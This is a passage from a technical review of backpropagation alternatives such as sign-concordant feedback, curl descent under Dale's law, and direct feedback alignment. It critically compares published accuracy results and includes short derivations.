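| Jiménez Sanfiz and Akrout, ResNet-18 | 30.4% | 35.0% (uniform), 36.5% (fixed random), 37.2% (redrawn) |

Feedback weights of uniform size gave the lowest error in the last row, as expected from the geometry, but the variants differ only slightly. In both studies, the gap to backpropagation on ResNet-18 is just under five points.

The small gap may seem surprising for an 18-layer network, since by the estimate above almost no agreement remains at that depth. Skip connections may be one reason, because they carry the error back without any feedback weights, so part of the signal reaches the lower layers undamaged. But they can't be the whole explanation, because sign feedback also worked in AlexNet, which has no skip connections (although it is shallower, and Xiao and colleagues had added batch normalisation).

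Xiao and colleagues also measured the angle between the forward weights and their signs during training. It shrank in the last three layers and grew in the others. They suggest that it grew because the weights became sparser, with a few large values and many small ones. The formula above supports this, since the cosine with uniform feedback is 0.71 for weights with a Laplace distribution and 0.80 for Gaussian weights, which have lighter tails.

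On COCO, a dataset for locating objects in photographs, sign feedback trailed backpropagation in training loss by more than it did on ImageNet. Xiao and colleagues used settings that earlier work had tuned for backpropagation, so the results probably understate what sign feedback can do.

The overall size of the feedback weights also matters. Moskovitz and colleagues trained a network with nine convolutional layers on ImageNet, and backpropagation gave an error of 45.5%. Feedback that matched the signs of the forward weights but kept its initial magnitudes gave 60.1%, and rescaling each feedback matrix to the norm of its forward matrix lowered this to 54.4%. Holding the norm of the forward weights constant instead gave 51.2%, against 46.9% for backpropagation under the same constraint. Matching signs is therefore not enough in a deep network if the forward weights grow while the feedback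 weights don't, because the mismatch in size compounds from layer to layer.

They also trained the network by backpropagation with enough random noise added to the signal to hold the angle at about 45°. The error was 46.0%, almost the same as without noise. Noise that averages zero cancels out over many steps, but the distortion from sign feedback persists as long as the weights change slowly. Two rules with the same alignment angle can therefore perform quite differently.

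More recent work has not closed the gap. In *Neural Architecture Search with Mixed Bio-inspired Learning Rules*, Hamzaoui and Baghdadi (2025) used an automatic search to choose the network's structure and a learning rule for each layer, from options that included random and sign-concordant feedback. They report 95.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 91.8% for a standard network with uniform sign feedback. They also call their 60.5% on ImageNet a record for brain-inspired rules, but Jiménez Sanfiz and Akrout had already reached 65.0% with uniform feedback.

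### Fine-tuning and adversarial attacks

Adapting a network that backpropagation has already trained is a less demanding use of sign feedback. In *Sign-Symmetry Learning Rules are Robust Fine-Tuners*, Berriche, Adjal and Baghdadi (2025) started from AlexNet, VGG-16 (a deeper network without skip connections) and ResNet-18, all trained on ImageNet. They replaced the last layer, then trained every weight for 10 or 20 passes through the data with either backpropagation or one of the three sign-concordant rules. The tasks were image classification and image retrieval, in which the network turns each picture into a 32-bit code and a search returns pictures with similar codes.

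In retrieval, the uniform and fixed random versions beat backpropagation in 6 of 12 combinations of network and dataset. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, for example, uniform feedback reached a mean average precision (out of 100) of 80.6 with VGG-16, against 77.5 for backpropagation, but only 57.1 with ResNet-18, against 67.9.

The main claim is that networks trained with sign feedback resist adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image that make a network misclassify it, better than networks trained by backpropagation. Berriche and colleagues used two attacks that follow the network's gradient: the fast gradient sign method, which takes one step, and projected gradient descent, which here took five. As the permitted change grew, the accuracy of the ResNet-18 networks fine-tuned by backpropagation fell to zero, while that of the sign-trained networks declined gradually. The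 largest gap was 71.88 percentage points. In retrieval on ImageNet images, the score under the strongest attacks was about 12 after backpropagation and about 40 after sign feedback.

These numbers should be treated with caution because each seems to come from only 32 images, although the paper describes attacks on 5,000 images per dataset. Every classification accuracy in the main comparison is a multiple of 1/32, and so is the 71.88-point gap (23/32). Such a small sample would also explain how a fine-tuned AlexNet could score 87.5% on ImageNet, when the AlexNet that Xiao and colleagues trained by backpropagation got about 51%. One image changes the accuracy by about three percentage points, so most of the differences in ordinary accuracy mean little.

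The other reason is that the gains under gradient-based attacks are probably due mostly to misdirected attacks. Berriche and colleagues attribute the robustness to the approximate gradients, which mislead an attack that relies on them. But an attacker who knows the forward weights can calculate the true gradient and ignore the feedback weights, which play no part in how the finished network classifies an image. Neither kind of fine-tuning had a consistent advantage under two attacks that use only the network's answers. Berriche and colleagues say that a fair comparison needs attacks designed for these rules. In 2021, Jiménez Sanfiz and Akrout tested networks trained from the start with each rule. Under gradient-based attacks, only the networks trained with random feedback (FA and DFA) kept most of their accuracy. Those trained with sign feedback lost much of it, as the network trained by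 backpropagation did, although sign feedback with random sizes held up better than with uniform sizes. Random and sign feedback both gave more resistance than backpropagation to a gradient-free attack that changes a few pixels, but neither helped against one that changes square patches.

### Whether signs are easier to obtain than weights

The argument for sign feedback as a model of the brain is that it requires much less than backpropagation. According to *The brain as a blueprint* (2025), only the direction of influence, excitatory or inhibitory, has to be consistent between the forward and feedback paths. In *Two Routes to Scalable Credit Assignment without Weight Symmetry*, Kunin, Nayebi and colleagues (2020) question whether copying signs instantaneously is any more plausible than copying weights. Their objection applies to all the experiments above, where a feedback weight changes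 sign at the same moment as the matching forward weight. A sign contains less information than a weight, but it still has to be copied from the same distant synapse.

Xiao and colleagues reply that the brain may not need to copy signs. By Dale's law, the sign of a synapse depends on the type of the sending neuron, which is stable, so if development wires the feedback path with the right signs, they stay right throughout learning. Growing nerve fibres use chemical markers to find their targets, and Xiao and colleagues sketch a scheme in which two pairs of markers are enough to wire the signs correctly, provided every neuron obeys Dale's law.

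Yang and Li designed a more detailed circuit along these lines, with one type of excitatory neuron and two types of inhibitory neuron. All its synaptic weights are positive, and a neuron's type determines whether it excites or inhibits, so the forward and feedback weights automatically have the same sign. The circuit reached 99.6% accuracy on MNIST and 86.9% on CIFAR-10. Two methods based on backpropagation for similar spiking networks reached 89.2% and 91.8% on CIFAR-10. In their tests, Yang and Li assumed that the excitatory and inhibitory feedback weights were already perfectly balanced, and they let the input weights have either sign.

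However, signs that come from neuron types carry less information than the signs in the other experiments. If a hidden neuron is excitatory, all its output weights and feedback weights are positive. When the sizes of the feedback weights are independent of the sizes of the output weights, the true signal and the feedback signal share only a term proportional to the sum of the errors. In a classifier with the usual loss, the output errors add up to zero, because the target and predicted probabilities each add up to 1. The shared term is then zero, and so is the expected agreement, as with random feedback. The error (1, −1) in the one-neuron example also adds up to zero. Networks with an independent sign for every weight don't have this problem, because their signs differ from output to output.

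Matching the pattern of connections would recover part of what is lost. Suppose each hidden neuron connects to a random quarter of the outputs, feedback connections exist exactly where forward ones do, and all weight sizes are independent and follow the positive half of a Gaussian. For errors that sum to zero, the cosine is about 0.57. But the wiring would have to be specific to individual pairs of neurons, which neuron types alone can't provide. The forward weights could also still align with the feedback, as in feedback alignment.

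Fixing the signs early can also increase error. When Moskovitz and colleagues froze the sign of every weight after 5 of 100 passes through ImageNet, their network's error rose from 51.2% to 66.1%. The freeze restricts what the forward weights can represent, so the increase may not come from the feedback. Each neuron also kept a mixture of positive and negative weights, so the experiment doesn't test fixed neuron types. The result still shows that a network can need sign changes after the earliest stage of training.

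In *Sign Lock-In*, Sakai and Ichikawa (2026) tracked the weights of a Transformer, the type of network behind current language models, and found that most kept their initial sign during ordinary training. A weight can change sign only by passing through zero, and it rarely returns to zero once it has moved well away. The effect was stronger in larger models, across a range from about 30 million to more than 10 billion weights, and weaker with small batches and a constant learning rate.

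This suggests that feedback signs copied once, at the start of training, could stay mostly correct. If a tenth of the forward weights later changed sign at random, the cosine in each layer would fall by only a fifth. But these measurements come from training by backpropagation, and training with sign feedback may flip more or fewer signs.

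## Learning rules with reversed signs at some synapses

The rules described so far change the teaching signal that a neuron receives. A synapse can also receive the correct signal but change in the wrong direction, strengthening when backpropagation would weaken it. If every synapse did this, the loss would increase and the network would learn nothing. Ninou and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) studied networks in which only some neurons have reversed synapses. A small share of reversed synapses often does no harm, and in some networks it speeds up learning.

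### Curl descent

Take a linear network with one hidden layer and a single output, with input weights A, output weights W and error e. The rule, which Ninou and colleagues call curl descent, gives each input neuron i and each hidden neuron j a fixed sign d, either +1 or −1, and applies that sign to all of the neuron's outgoing synapses:

change in the weight from hidden neuron j to the output = η dⱼ e hⱼ

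change in the weight from input i to hidden neuron j = η dᵢ (Wⱼe) xᵢ

If every d is +1, this is backpropagation. A neuron with d = −1 is "flipped". The teaching signal Wⱼe is exact, so curl descent doesn't solve the weight transport problem. It is meant to let researchers control the strength of the curl term by choosing how many neurons to flip. In feedback alignment, that term depends on B.

A rule that flips the sign for some neurons but not others fails the symmetry test, even if only the output weights learn. The derivative of the update to output weight j with respect to output weight k is −dⱼhⱼhₖ, and the derivative of the update to k with respect to j is −dₖhⱼhₖ. These differ whenever the signs dⱼ and dₖ differ and both neurons are active.

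### Dale's law

Curl terms could arise in the brain because it contains both excitatory and inhibitory neurons. Under Dale's law, a neuron either excites all its targets or inhibits them all. The law goes back to Henry Dale's 1934 suggestion that a neuron releases the same transmitter at all its endings. According to *Paradoxical network excitation by glutamate release from VGluT3+ GABAergic interneurons*, almost all neurons in the cortex either release glutamate and excite their targets or release GABA and inhibit them, but some neurons elsewhere release two transmitters with different effects.

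Suppose every synapse grows stronger when its sending neuron is active and its target should be more active. At an excitatory synapse, this raises the target's activity as intended, but at an inhibitory synapse, it suppresses the target further. A network that obeys Dale's law can therefore follow the gradient only if its inhibitory synapses use the opposite rule from its excitatory ones.

Artificial networks with fixed neuron types usually follow the gradient. *Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the restriction often makes training slower or less stable, although it can help some recurrent networks, in which neurons feed back to one another. *Learning in Deep Networks under Dale's Constraint* (2026) criticizes earlier work of this kind for combining a realistic architecture with an implausible way of learning. The slower or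 less stable training comes from restricting the weights, whereas curl terms come from the updates.

### Hebbian learning with two types of neuron

Ninou and colleagues derive curl terms from Hebbian learning, in which a synapse strengthens when the neurons at both its ends are active together. Let f be the external input to a recurrent network, Rᵢⱼ ≥ 0 the size of the synapse from neuron j to neuron i, and D a diagonal matrix with +1 for each excitatory neuron and −1 for each inhibitory one. The network's activity y settles where y = f + RDy. If the recurrent weights are small, y is approximately f + r, where r = RDf is the external input that reaches each neuron after passing through one recurrent synapse.

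Hebbian learning changes Rᵢⱼ in proportion to yᵢyⱼ, usually with some weight decay:

yᵢyⱼ ≈ fᵢfⱼ + rᵢfⱼ + fᵢrⱼ

The term fᵢfⱼ is constant and weight decay is a gradient, so only the two terms that contain r can fail the symmetry test.

A two-neuron example shows when the rule can be the gradient of a loss. Let neuron 1 connect to itself with weight a, and let the two neurons connect to each other with weight b in both directions. The rule treats i and j alike, so the weights in the two directions stay equal. Then r₁ = a d₁f₁ + b d₂f₂. The update to a is 2r₁f₁, and its derivative with respect to b is 2d₂f₁f₂. The update to b is r₁f₂ + f₁r₂, and its derivative with respect to a is d₁f₁f₂. Because b stands for two synapses, its update counts twice, so the rule can be a gradient only if 2d₂f₁f₂ = 2d₁f₁f₂. This holds if both neurons have the same type (d₁ = d₂) or if one of them receives no external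 input (f₁ = 0 or f₂ = 0). For inputs that vary over time, the average of f₁f₂ replaces the product, so the condition also holds if the inputs are uncorrelated and this average is zero.

Curl terms can also arise without a mixture of neuron types. If the connections in the two directions have different strengths, the test compares 2d₂f₁f₂ with d₁f₁f₂, which differ even when both neurons are excitatory. The paper makes the same point in its appendix and therefore restricts the comparison to symmetric weights.

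Learning in some circuits with both excitatory and inhibitory neurons does follow a gradient. Ninou and colleagues study a design that Pehlevan and colleagues derived from an objective function in 2015. Input neurons excite a layer of excitatory neurons, which exchange signals with inhibitory neurons. The inhibitory neurons get no external input, and recurrent neurons of the same type don't connect to each other. Most of the unwanted terms then describe changes to synapses that don't exist. The remaining terms, up to third order in the weights, are the gradient of an objective that rewards the excitatory neurons for capturing variation in the input and penalises them for repeating each other. Curl terms return if the inhibitory neurons receive input directly or if recurrent neurons of the same type connect to each other.

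### Two weights on a circle

In the smallest network, where e = 1 − WA, flipping the hidden neuron reverses the update to W:

dA/dt = We

dW/dt = −Ae

The time derivative of A² + W² is 2AWe − 2WAe = 0, so A² + W² stays constant and the weights move on a circle around the origin. Under gradient descent, A² − W² stays constant instead, and the weights move along hyperbolas.

A circle contains a solution only if it meets the curve AW = 1. Since A² + W² = (A − W)² + 2AW, every point on that curve has A² + W² ≥ 2, with equality at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). For a general positive target s, the solution curve is AW = s, and the smallest circle that meets it is A² + W² = 2s. The paper gives the boundary circle as A² + W² = s, which is too small to meet the curve.

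The direction of motion depends on the error alone, because the angle of the point (A, W) changes at the rate −e. The weights move clockwise when the output is too small and anticlockwise when it is too large. The error changes at the rate

de/dt = −(W² − A²) e

so it shrinks when |W| > |A| and grows when |W| < |A|. Half of the solution curve is therefore unstable. A circle with A² + W² above 2 crosses the curve at four points, two stable and two unstable.

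The table compares curl descent with gradient descent from four starting points. It gives the time each rule takes to bring the error below 0.01 and keep it there, in units of 1/η steps. The steps are very small.

| Start (A, W) | Curl descent ends at | Time | Gradient descent ends at | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | cycles forever | – | (1, 1) | 2.8 |
| (0.5, 1.8) | (0.56, 1.78) | 0.8 | (0.55, 1.81) | 0.6 |
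| (1.8, 0.5) | (−0.56, −1.78) | 3.0 | (1.81, 0.55) | 0.6 |
| (1.5, −1.49) | (−0.49, −2.06) | 1.5 | (1.01, 0.99) | 7.0 |

From (0.5, 0.5), A² + W² is 0.5, so the circle is too small to meet the curve. The weights go round the circle once every 6.5 units of time, while the error swings between 0.75 and 1.25. The second and third starting points lie on the same circle and both have an error of 0.1. The second is near a stable solution and settles there, but the third is near an unstable one, so it moves away, and the error rises to about 2.7 before the weights reach a stable solution on the opposite side.

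The last row shows how reversed signs can speed up learning. Under gradient descent the origin is a saddle, a point where the gradient is zero and the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. Gradient descent from (1.5, −1.49) first moves almost straight toward the origin, comes within 0.17 of it, and slows down because both updates are nearly zero there. Curl descent stays at a fixed distance from the origin, so it goes around it and reaches a solution in about a fifth of the time. The error rises very slightly at the start because |A| is just above |W|.

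Small starting weights help feedback alignment, but here learning fails to converge from any start with A² + W² below 2. Because this network has only one hidden neuron, flipping it reverses a whole layer. Larger networks allow a milder test.

### Cycles and the natural gradient

Shoji and colleagues proved that rules that lower the loss over some window of time are natural gradient descent under some metric. Their theorem can apply to curl descent, which multiplies the negative gradient by a diagonal matrix with both +1 and −1 entries. Ninou and colleagues argue that it doesn't, because a metric can't have negative eigenvalues, but another matrix may produce the same update. At (0.5, 1.8), the update makes an angle of 31° with the negative gradient, so the formula of Shoji and colleagues gives a valid metric there and all along the path to the solution. In the run from (1.8, 0.5), the loss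 rises at first but is lower three units of time later, so the version of the theorem that averages the loss over a window applies.

The cycle from (0.5, 0.5), however, is one of the loops the theorem doesn't cover, and Ninou and colleagues are right to give it as a counterexample in continuous time.

The weights stay on the circle only in the limit of extremely small steps. A finite step moves them along a tangent, and so slightly outwards. Each step multiplies A² + W² by 1 + η²e², and the weights spiral outwards until their circle meets the solution curve. With a learning rate of 0.1, the run from (0.5, 0.5) reaches zero error after about two and a half turns, or 200 to 250 steps. With a learning rate of 0.01, it takes about 20,000 steps. Even these runs lower the loss over a long enough window.

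### How many neurons can be flipped in a large network

In larger networks, Ninou and colleagues asked when the solution manifold, the set of weights with zero error, stays stable. They used linear networks with M inputs, N hidden neurons and one output, whose targets come from a random "teacher" network of the same shape. With one output, the error matrix E = T − WA is a row with one entry per input. If the inputs are whitened, it changes at the rate

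dE/dt = −E S

S = |W|² D₁ + AᵀD₂A

D₁ holds the signs of the input neurons and D₂ those of the hidden neurons. If all the eigenvalues of S are positive, every small error near a solution shrinks. With no flipped neurons, S is |W|² times the identity matrix plus AᵀA, so its eigenvalues are positive. Flipped neurons subtract from S, but the solutions stay stable as long as the unflipped neurons contribute more in every direction.

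The outcome depends on the ratio M/N of inputs to hidden neurons. Ninou and colleagues assume that the weights at a solution resemble ordinary random initial weights. For very large networks, they then use random matrix theory to find when the smallest eigenvalue of S reaches zero.

Flipping input neurons reverses some of the weights into the hidden layer. Each flipped input contributes −|W|² to S, and AᵀA has to make up for it. The entries of AᵀA are larger when there are many hidden neurons per input, so wide hidden layers are safer. Ninou and colleagues put the critical ratio at about 0.3 and describe it as depending only weakly on the share of flipped neurons. Solving their equations gives these values:

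| Share of input neurons flipped | Largest ratio of inputs to hidden neurons with stable solutions |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.45 |
| 20% | 0.39 |
| 50% | 0.31 |
| 100% | 0.25 |

In the last row, the solutions remain stable even when every weight into the hidden layer changes in the wrong direction, if there are more than four hidden neurons per input. This is because the output weights correct errors faster than the input weights create them. Feedback alignment can have stable solutions with the wrong sign for the same reason.

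Flipping hidden neurons reverses some of the output weights' updates. At most half can be flipped, and the same equations show that a network can approach this limit only when its hidden neurons vastly outnumber its inputs:

| Ratio of inputs to hidden neurons | Largest share of hidden neurons that can be flipped |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 41% |
| 0.1 | 24% |
| 1 | 5.5% |
| 10 | 0.6% |

These limits concern only whether small errors near a solution die out, not whether training from a distant starting point will reach a solution.

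### Chaos and recovery

To see what happens beyond these limits, Ninou and colleagues simulated linear networks with 220 input and hidden neurons in total. They trained each network on 250 examples for 100,000 passes, rescaling both weight matrices to their original size after every pass to keep the simulation numerically stable.

Learning became chaotic when too many input neurons were flipped. In a network with a ratio of 0.8 and 60% of its inputs flipped, the weights never settled and became uncorrelated with their earlier values. The test error stayed high. The paper compares this to the chaos in large random networks of neurons, where the activity fluctuates instead of the weights.

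Flipped hidden neurons did much less damage. The networks usually reached a low test error, even where the solutions are unstable in theory. To check this instability, Ninou and colleagues started some networks at a solution and moved the weights by only 10⁻¹⁵. The error spiked and then fell again as the weights moved to a different, stable solution, much as in the two-weight run from (1.8, 0.5). Networks of tanh neurons behaved similarly in both cases, but instability began at lower ratios of inputs to hidden neurons.

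Ninou and colleagues suspect that flipped hidden neurons do less harm because the network has only one output. The conserved quantities suggest another reason. For a flipped hidden neuron in a linear network, the sum of its squared input weights plus its squared output weight stays constant in continuous time, as in the two-weight network, so its weights can't grow without limit. With flipped inputs, the constant is the sum of the squared input weights from unflipped neurons, minus the sum from flipped neurons, minus the squared output weight. All the weights can grow together while this quantity stays the same. Rescaling after every pass prevents such growth, so it may affect the chaotic behaviour found in the simulations.

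### One flipped weight among 1,010

Ninou and colleagues trained a network of tanh neurons with 100 inputs, 10 hidden neurons, one output and 1,010 weights in total. When they flipped a single hidden neuron, which reverses the updates to one output weight, the network learned faster than it did with gradient descent.

Curl descent's advantage was statistically significant with 500 or more training examples and increased with more data. It held for a wide range of starting weights. Both rules did badly when the teacher's weights were large, which makes its function more complicated. With simpler teachers, curl descent was consistently better. The advantage shrank with more flipped hidden neurons but remained even when half of them were flipped.

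The effect was smaller with ReLU neurons, and establishing it took 40 runs instead of 10, but it was significant with at least 1,000 examples. Curl descent also learned faster without rescaling the weights, over a broad range of settings.

Ninou and colleagues attribute the speed-up to faster escape from saddles, where the gradient is almost zero and gradient descent can spend a long time. This can happen when several hidden neurons have small weights or do nearly the same thing, so changing any one of them has little effect. A flipped neuron keeps moving uphill there, which changes the network's output and therefore the error sent to the other nine neurons. Those neurons follow the gradient and can use the new error to move away from the saddle. One flipped weight is enough because it only has to change the error signal, while the other 1,009 weights do the learning.

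This explanation has been clearly demonstrated only in the two-weight case, and for the larger network it is plausible but not proved. Ninou and colleagues say that a full account would need to analyze the whole learning path, not only the points where learning can stop. The linear theory also puts the larger network well outside the stable region, since 10% of its hidden neurons are flipped and the limit is 0.6% for a ratio of 10. That theory applies to very large networks, so it is only a rough guide to one with ten hidden neurons. Still, it suggests that the flipped neuron speeds up learning partly by making some solutions unstable and steering the network to others.

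The experiment's baseline was plain gradient descent on the full training set. Momentum and the noise from small batches can also carry a network past saddles, so the experiment does not show that a flipped weight would help in ordinary training. Ninou and colleagues list as limits that all the networks had one hidden layer and a single output, that the inputs were independent random numbers, and that all of a neuron's outgoing synapses were given the same sign. Results could differ for deeper or recurrent networks, or for structured inputs such as images.

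### When rotation helps

Niu and colleagues study whether it is possible to predict that a curl term will speed up learning, using the flow networks described earlier. Their rotation is gentler than that of curl descent because it affects the loss on the chosen example only because the steps have finite length.

They compare an ordinary step with the average of two rotated steps, one clockwise and one anticlockwise. To leading order, the average loss after the rotated steps differs from the loss after the ordinary one by η²Ω²Q, where Ω is the strength of the rotation and

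Q = (|G|² − eᵀH) / 2n

Here n is the number of training examples, G is the change in the outputs that the rotation causes, and H measures how the path of the outputs bends as the weights move. The term |G|² raises the loss, because if the outputs moved in a straight line, the loss averaged over steps to both sides would increase. The term eᵀH is positive when the path bends towards the targets, and rotation helps when eᵀH exceeds |G|².

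Niu and colleagues tested whether the ratio of eᵀH to |G|², measured on a single training example, predicts the sign of Q for the whole dataset. The prediction was correct in 97.1% of 1,000 new cases. Rotation never helped when each node split its flow evenly, but it helped in 94.5% of cases when the flow was most concentrated on a few routes.

Better single steps did not lead to a lower final loss. In 960 training runs, they allowed a rotation only when this test predicted a benefit, and compared the final loss with that of the same network trained without rotation. One version took smaller steps throughout to leave room for rotations, and its final loss was 0.0080 higher on average. A second version took smaller steps only when it rotated, which reduced the gap to 0.0050.

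This happens because each rotation moves the network to different weights, and all later steps start from there. The second version recovered most of the loss reduction that the first had missed by taking small steps, but slower progress from the new weights cancelled 93% of that gain. A rule that evaluates only the next step can't detect this slowdown.

The networks were linear, with three outputs and hidden layers of three neurons, and they used exact error signals, so these numbers may not carry over to curl descent. The two studies also tested gradient descent under different conditions. Ninou and colleagues found their clearest gain where it was stuck near a saddle, and a disturbance there can save far more time than it wastes. Niu and colleagues did not build such an obstacle into their comparison, and ordinary descent was hard to beat.

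## Why fixed random feedback fails in deep and convolutional networks

With fixed random feedback, a network with one hidden layer can match backpropagation on simple tasks. In many attempts to repeat this with deep and convolutional networks on harder image datasets, accuracy has usually fallen far short of backpropagation's and has sometimes been no better than guessing.

### Direct feedback alignment

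Feedback alignment sends the error back one layer at a time. Direct feedback alignment, which Nøkland (2016) introduced in *Direct Feedback Alignment Provides Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, sends the output error straight to every hidden layer. If Bₗ is the fixed random matrix that feeds layer l, the two teaching signals are

FA: δₗ = (Bₗ δₗ₊₁) × slope

DFA: δₗ = (Bₗ e) × slope

where the slope factor belongs to layer l's own neurons. In FA, Bₗ has one column per neuron in the layer above. In DFA, it has one column per output.

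Under FA, as under backpropagation, a layer can't compute its update until the layer above has finished computing its own, a constraint called backward locking. Under DFA, all hidden layers can compute their updates at the same time once the output error is known, although activity still has to pass forward through the layers in order. *Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training* (Lin, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the backward computation time for a 32-layer network as 3.45 milliseconds per step with backpropagation and 0.24 with DFA. The DFA figure is the time of the slowest single layer, so it assumes that every layer has its own processor.

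DFA also suits special hardware, because its feedback path consists only of multiplications by fixed random matrices. Lin and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which optical processors perform these multiplications by scattering light, with much higher throughput and energy efficiency than backpropagation on conventional hardware.

Nøkland argued that the alignment mechanism of the shallow network, in which a layer's feedback weights shape its activity and, through it, the forward weights of the layer above, repeats at every layer of a deep network. The proof assumes that each example's update direction stays constant during training, and it does not show that the error falls.

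In Nøkland's experiments, DFA worked well in fully connected networks and less well in convolutional ones. The table gives accuracy on test images.

| Network | Dataset | Backpropagation | FA | DFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 hidden layers of 240 neurons | MNIST | 97.8% | 97.8% | 97.7% |
| 100 hidden layers of 240 neurons | MNIST | did not converge | did not converge | 96.1% |
| 3 hidden layers of 1,000 neurons | CIFAR-10 | 54.9% | 53.0% | 52.6% |
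| Convolutional | CIFAR-10 | 77.5% | 72.9% | 73.1% |
| Convolutional | CIFAR-100 | 48.3% | 39.5% | 41.0% |

The 100-layer result is less impressive than it looks, because backpropagation can train networks that deep from better starting weights. Nøkland attributes backpropagation's failure here to the very simple initialisation. The gap in the last two rows turned out to matter more, because it grew with the size of the problem.

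### The record on larger image networks

Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures*, ran the first test of such rules on ImageNet. Their network had seven locally connected layers, in which each neuron sees a small patch of the image but has its own weights. Feedback alignment (FA) did better than the variants of target propagation, a family of methods that trains separate feedback connections to give each layer a target activity. FA classified 6.9% of the images correctly, against 28.6% for backpropagation. They tuned each method separately but had chosen the network to suit target propagation.

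They could not run DFA because its feedback matrices did not fit in 16 gigabytes of memory. Each matrix connects every output to every neuron of a layer, and a convolutional layer has many neurons. Launay, Poli and Krzakala (2019), in *Principled Training of Neural Networks with Direct Feedback Alignment*, avoided this problem by drawing one random matrix for the largest layer and using slices of it for all the others. For VGG-16 on ImageNet, this reduced the feedback weights from 55 gigabytes to 13. The first layer of VGG-16 has 64 × 224 × 224 neurons, about 3.2 million, so with 1,000 outputs and four bytes per weight, its matrix takes up all 13 gigabytes.

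With the memory problem solved, they found that DFA could not train the network. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 with enlarged images was 1%, which is chance for 100 classes, and the learned filters looked completely random. They concluded that DFA's earlier successes with convolutional networks came mostly from the fully connected layers on top, since random filters can extract useful features from simple images.

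The table lists these results alongside those of Moskovitz and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues, who also tested random feedback in their work on sign-concordant feedback.

| Source | Network | Dataset | Backpropagation | Random feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bartunov and colleagues | 7 locally connected layers | ImageNet | 28.6% | 6.9% (FA) |
| Moskovitz and colleagues | small convolutional network | CIFAR-10 | 82.8% | 73.4% (FA), 71.4% (DFA) |
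| Moskovitz and colleagues | 9 convolutional layers | CIFAR-10 | 89.0% | 64.4% (FA) |
| Moskovitz and colleagues | 9 convolutional layers | ImageNet | 54.5% | 5.5% (FA) |
| Xiao and colleagues | ResNet-18 | ImageNet | 66.9% | 9.5% (FA) |
| Launay and colleagues, 2019 | VGG-16 | CIFAR-100 | 60% | 1% (DFA) |
| Launay and colleagues, 2019 | VGG-16 | ImageNet | 75.2% | 0.7% (DFA) |
| Lin and colleagues | ResNet-32, in 3 modules | ImageNet | 69.2% | 44.2% (DFA) |
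| Lin and colleagues | ViT-Tiny, in 3 modules | ImageNet | 73.6% | 0.7% (DFA) |

The two CIFAR-10 rows are the most telling. The deeper network improved backpropagation's accuracy by six points and lowered FA's by nine.

The 44.2% in the second-to-last row is not comparable with the others because Lin and colleagues used DFA only in part. They divided each network into three modules and sent the error to the modules through random matrices, but used ordinary backpropagation inside each one. Even with backpropagation inside the modules, DFA hardly trained ViT-Tiny, a small vision Transformer.

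### Other kinds of data

Launay, Poli and colleagues (2020) argued in *Direct Feedback Alignment Scales to Modern Deep Learning Tasks and Architectures* that DFA should not be tested only on image classification, and applied it to eleven architectures in four other domains.

One task was view synthesis, where a network, here fully connected and ten layers deep, learns a 3D scene from pictures and draws it from new angles. On computer-generated scenes, DFA scored 25.4 on a logarithmic scale of image quality (peak signal-to-noise ratio), against 31.0 for backpropagation. The gap corresponds to a squared error about 3.6 times as large for DFA. DFA beat some older methods trained by backpropagation, and its scenes stayed consistent from one angle to the next, although they looked less sharp.

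The recommender-system dataset has nearly 46 million examples of whether someone clicked on an item. The score is the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random clicked item above a random unclicked one.

| Model | Backpropagation | DFA |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow baseline (factorisation machine) | 0.7915 | – |
| DeepFM | 0.7954 | 0.7956 |
| Deep & Cross | 0.8104 | 0.8009 |
| AFN | 0.7933 | 0.7924 |

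DFA matches backpropagation on DeepFM and AFN, but in those models the deep part adds almost nothing to the shallow baseline. In Deep & Cross, where depth helped most, DFA achieved about half of the gain.

DFA also came close to backpropagation on three of five graph networks that classify nodes in a citation graph, even though graph convolutions share weights too. But nearly all of these networks had only two layers, and the version of DFA used for attention layers allowed some weight transport.

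The gap was larger for a Transformer trained on a language dataset of more than 100 million tokens. Launay and colleagues attribute it to design habits that suit backpropagation and would need rethinking for DFA. Their 2019 paper has some evidence for this. A fully connected network trained with DFA on CIFAR-10 reached 40.2% accuracy with ReLU, the usual choice in large networks, 46.5% with tanh, and 52.9% with a variant of ReLU that partly flips negative inputs. Still, ViT-Tiny's result in 2026 suggests that Transformers remain difficult to train with fixed feedback.

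### Errors that grow with depth

Feedback alignment passes the error through one random matrix after another, so mismatches in both size and direction compound, as they do with sign-concordant feedback.

Moskovitz and colleagues show that the size of FA's signal relative to backpropagation's can drift exponentially with the number of layers. If every layer's forward weights grow to 1.5 times the size of its feedback weights, FA's signal is 38 times smaller than backpropagation's after nine layers. Using separate formulas to set the initial sizes of the forward and feedback weights kept the drift within a factor of ten, but the remaining drift still lowered accuracy.

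They also measured the angle between the two signals in each layer. In shallow networks it fell from about 90° to about 45°, as Lillicrap and colleagues had found. In deeper networks it fell somewhat in the top layers but not in the lower ones. If each layer turned the signal by 45°, the same kind of estimate as for sign-concordant feedback would give a cosine of 0.04 after nine layers, or an angle of 87°.

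Xiao and colleagues raised FA's ImageNet accuracy with ResNet-18 from 9.5% to 27.0% by switching just the last layer to backpropagation.

DFA avoids the chain of random matrices, but it uses a single fixed matrix in place of all the weights and slopes that backpropagation uses to compute a low layer's signal. Lin and colleagues point out that the slopes depend on the input, so the correct feedback is different for every image, while Bₗ is always the same. The match gets worse as the number of nonlinear layers above increases. In their ResNet-32, DFA reached 72.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the network split into four modules and 60.6% with it split into sixteen, compared with 92.2% for backpropagation.

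To test their explanation, they replaced each matrix with a small nonlinear network and used its derivatives as feedback, so that the feedback varied with the layer's activity. When the small networks' weights were random and fixed, accuracy in the four-module setting rose from 72.7% to 76.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 27.2% to 40.1% on CIFAR-100. Training the small networks raised accuracy to 85.4% and 55.4%, but this is no longer fixed random feedback.

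It is not obvious why the random version helps, since a random nonlinear network resembles the layers above no better than a random matrix does. The random network may make the teaching signals more varied, which would fit the findings on effective rank below.

### Weight sharing

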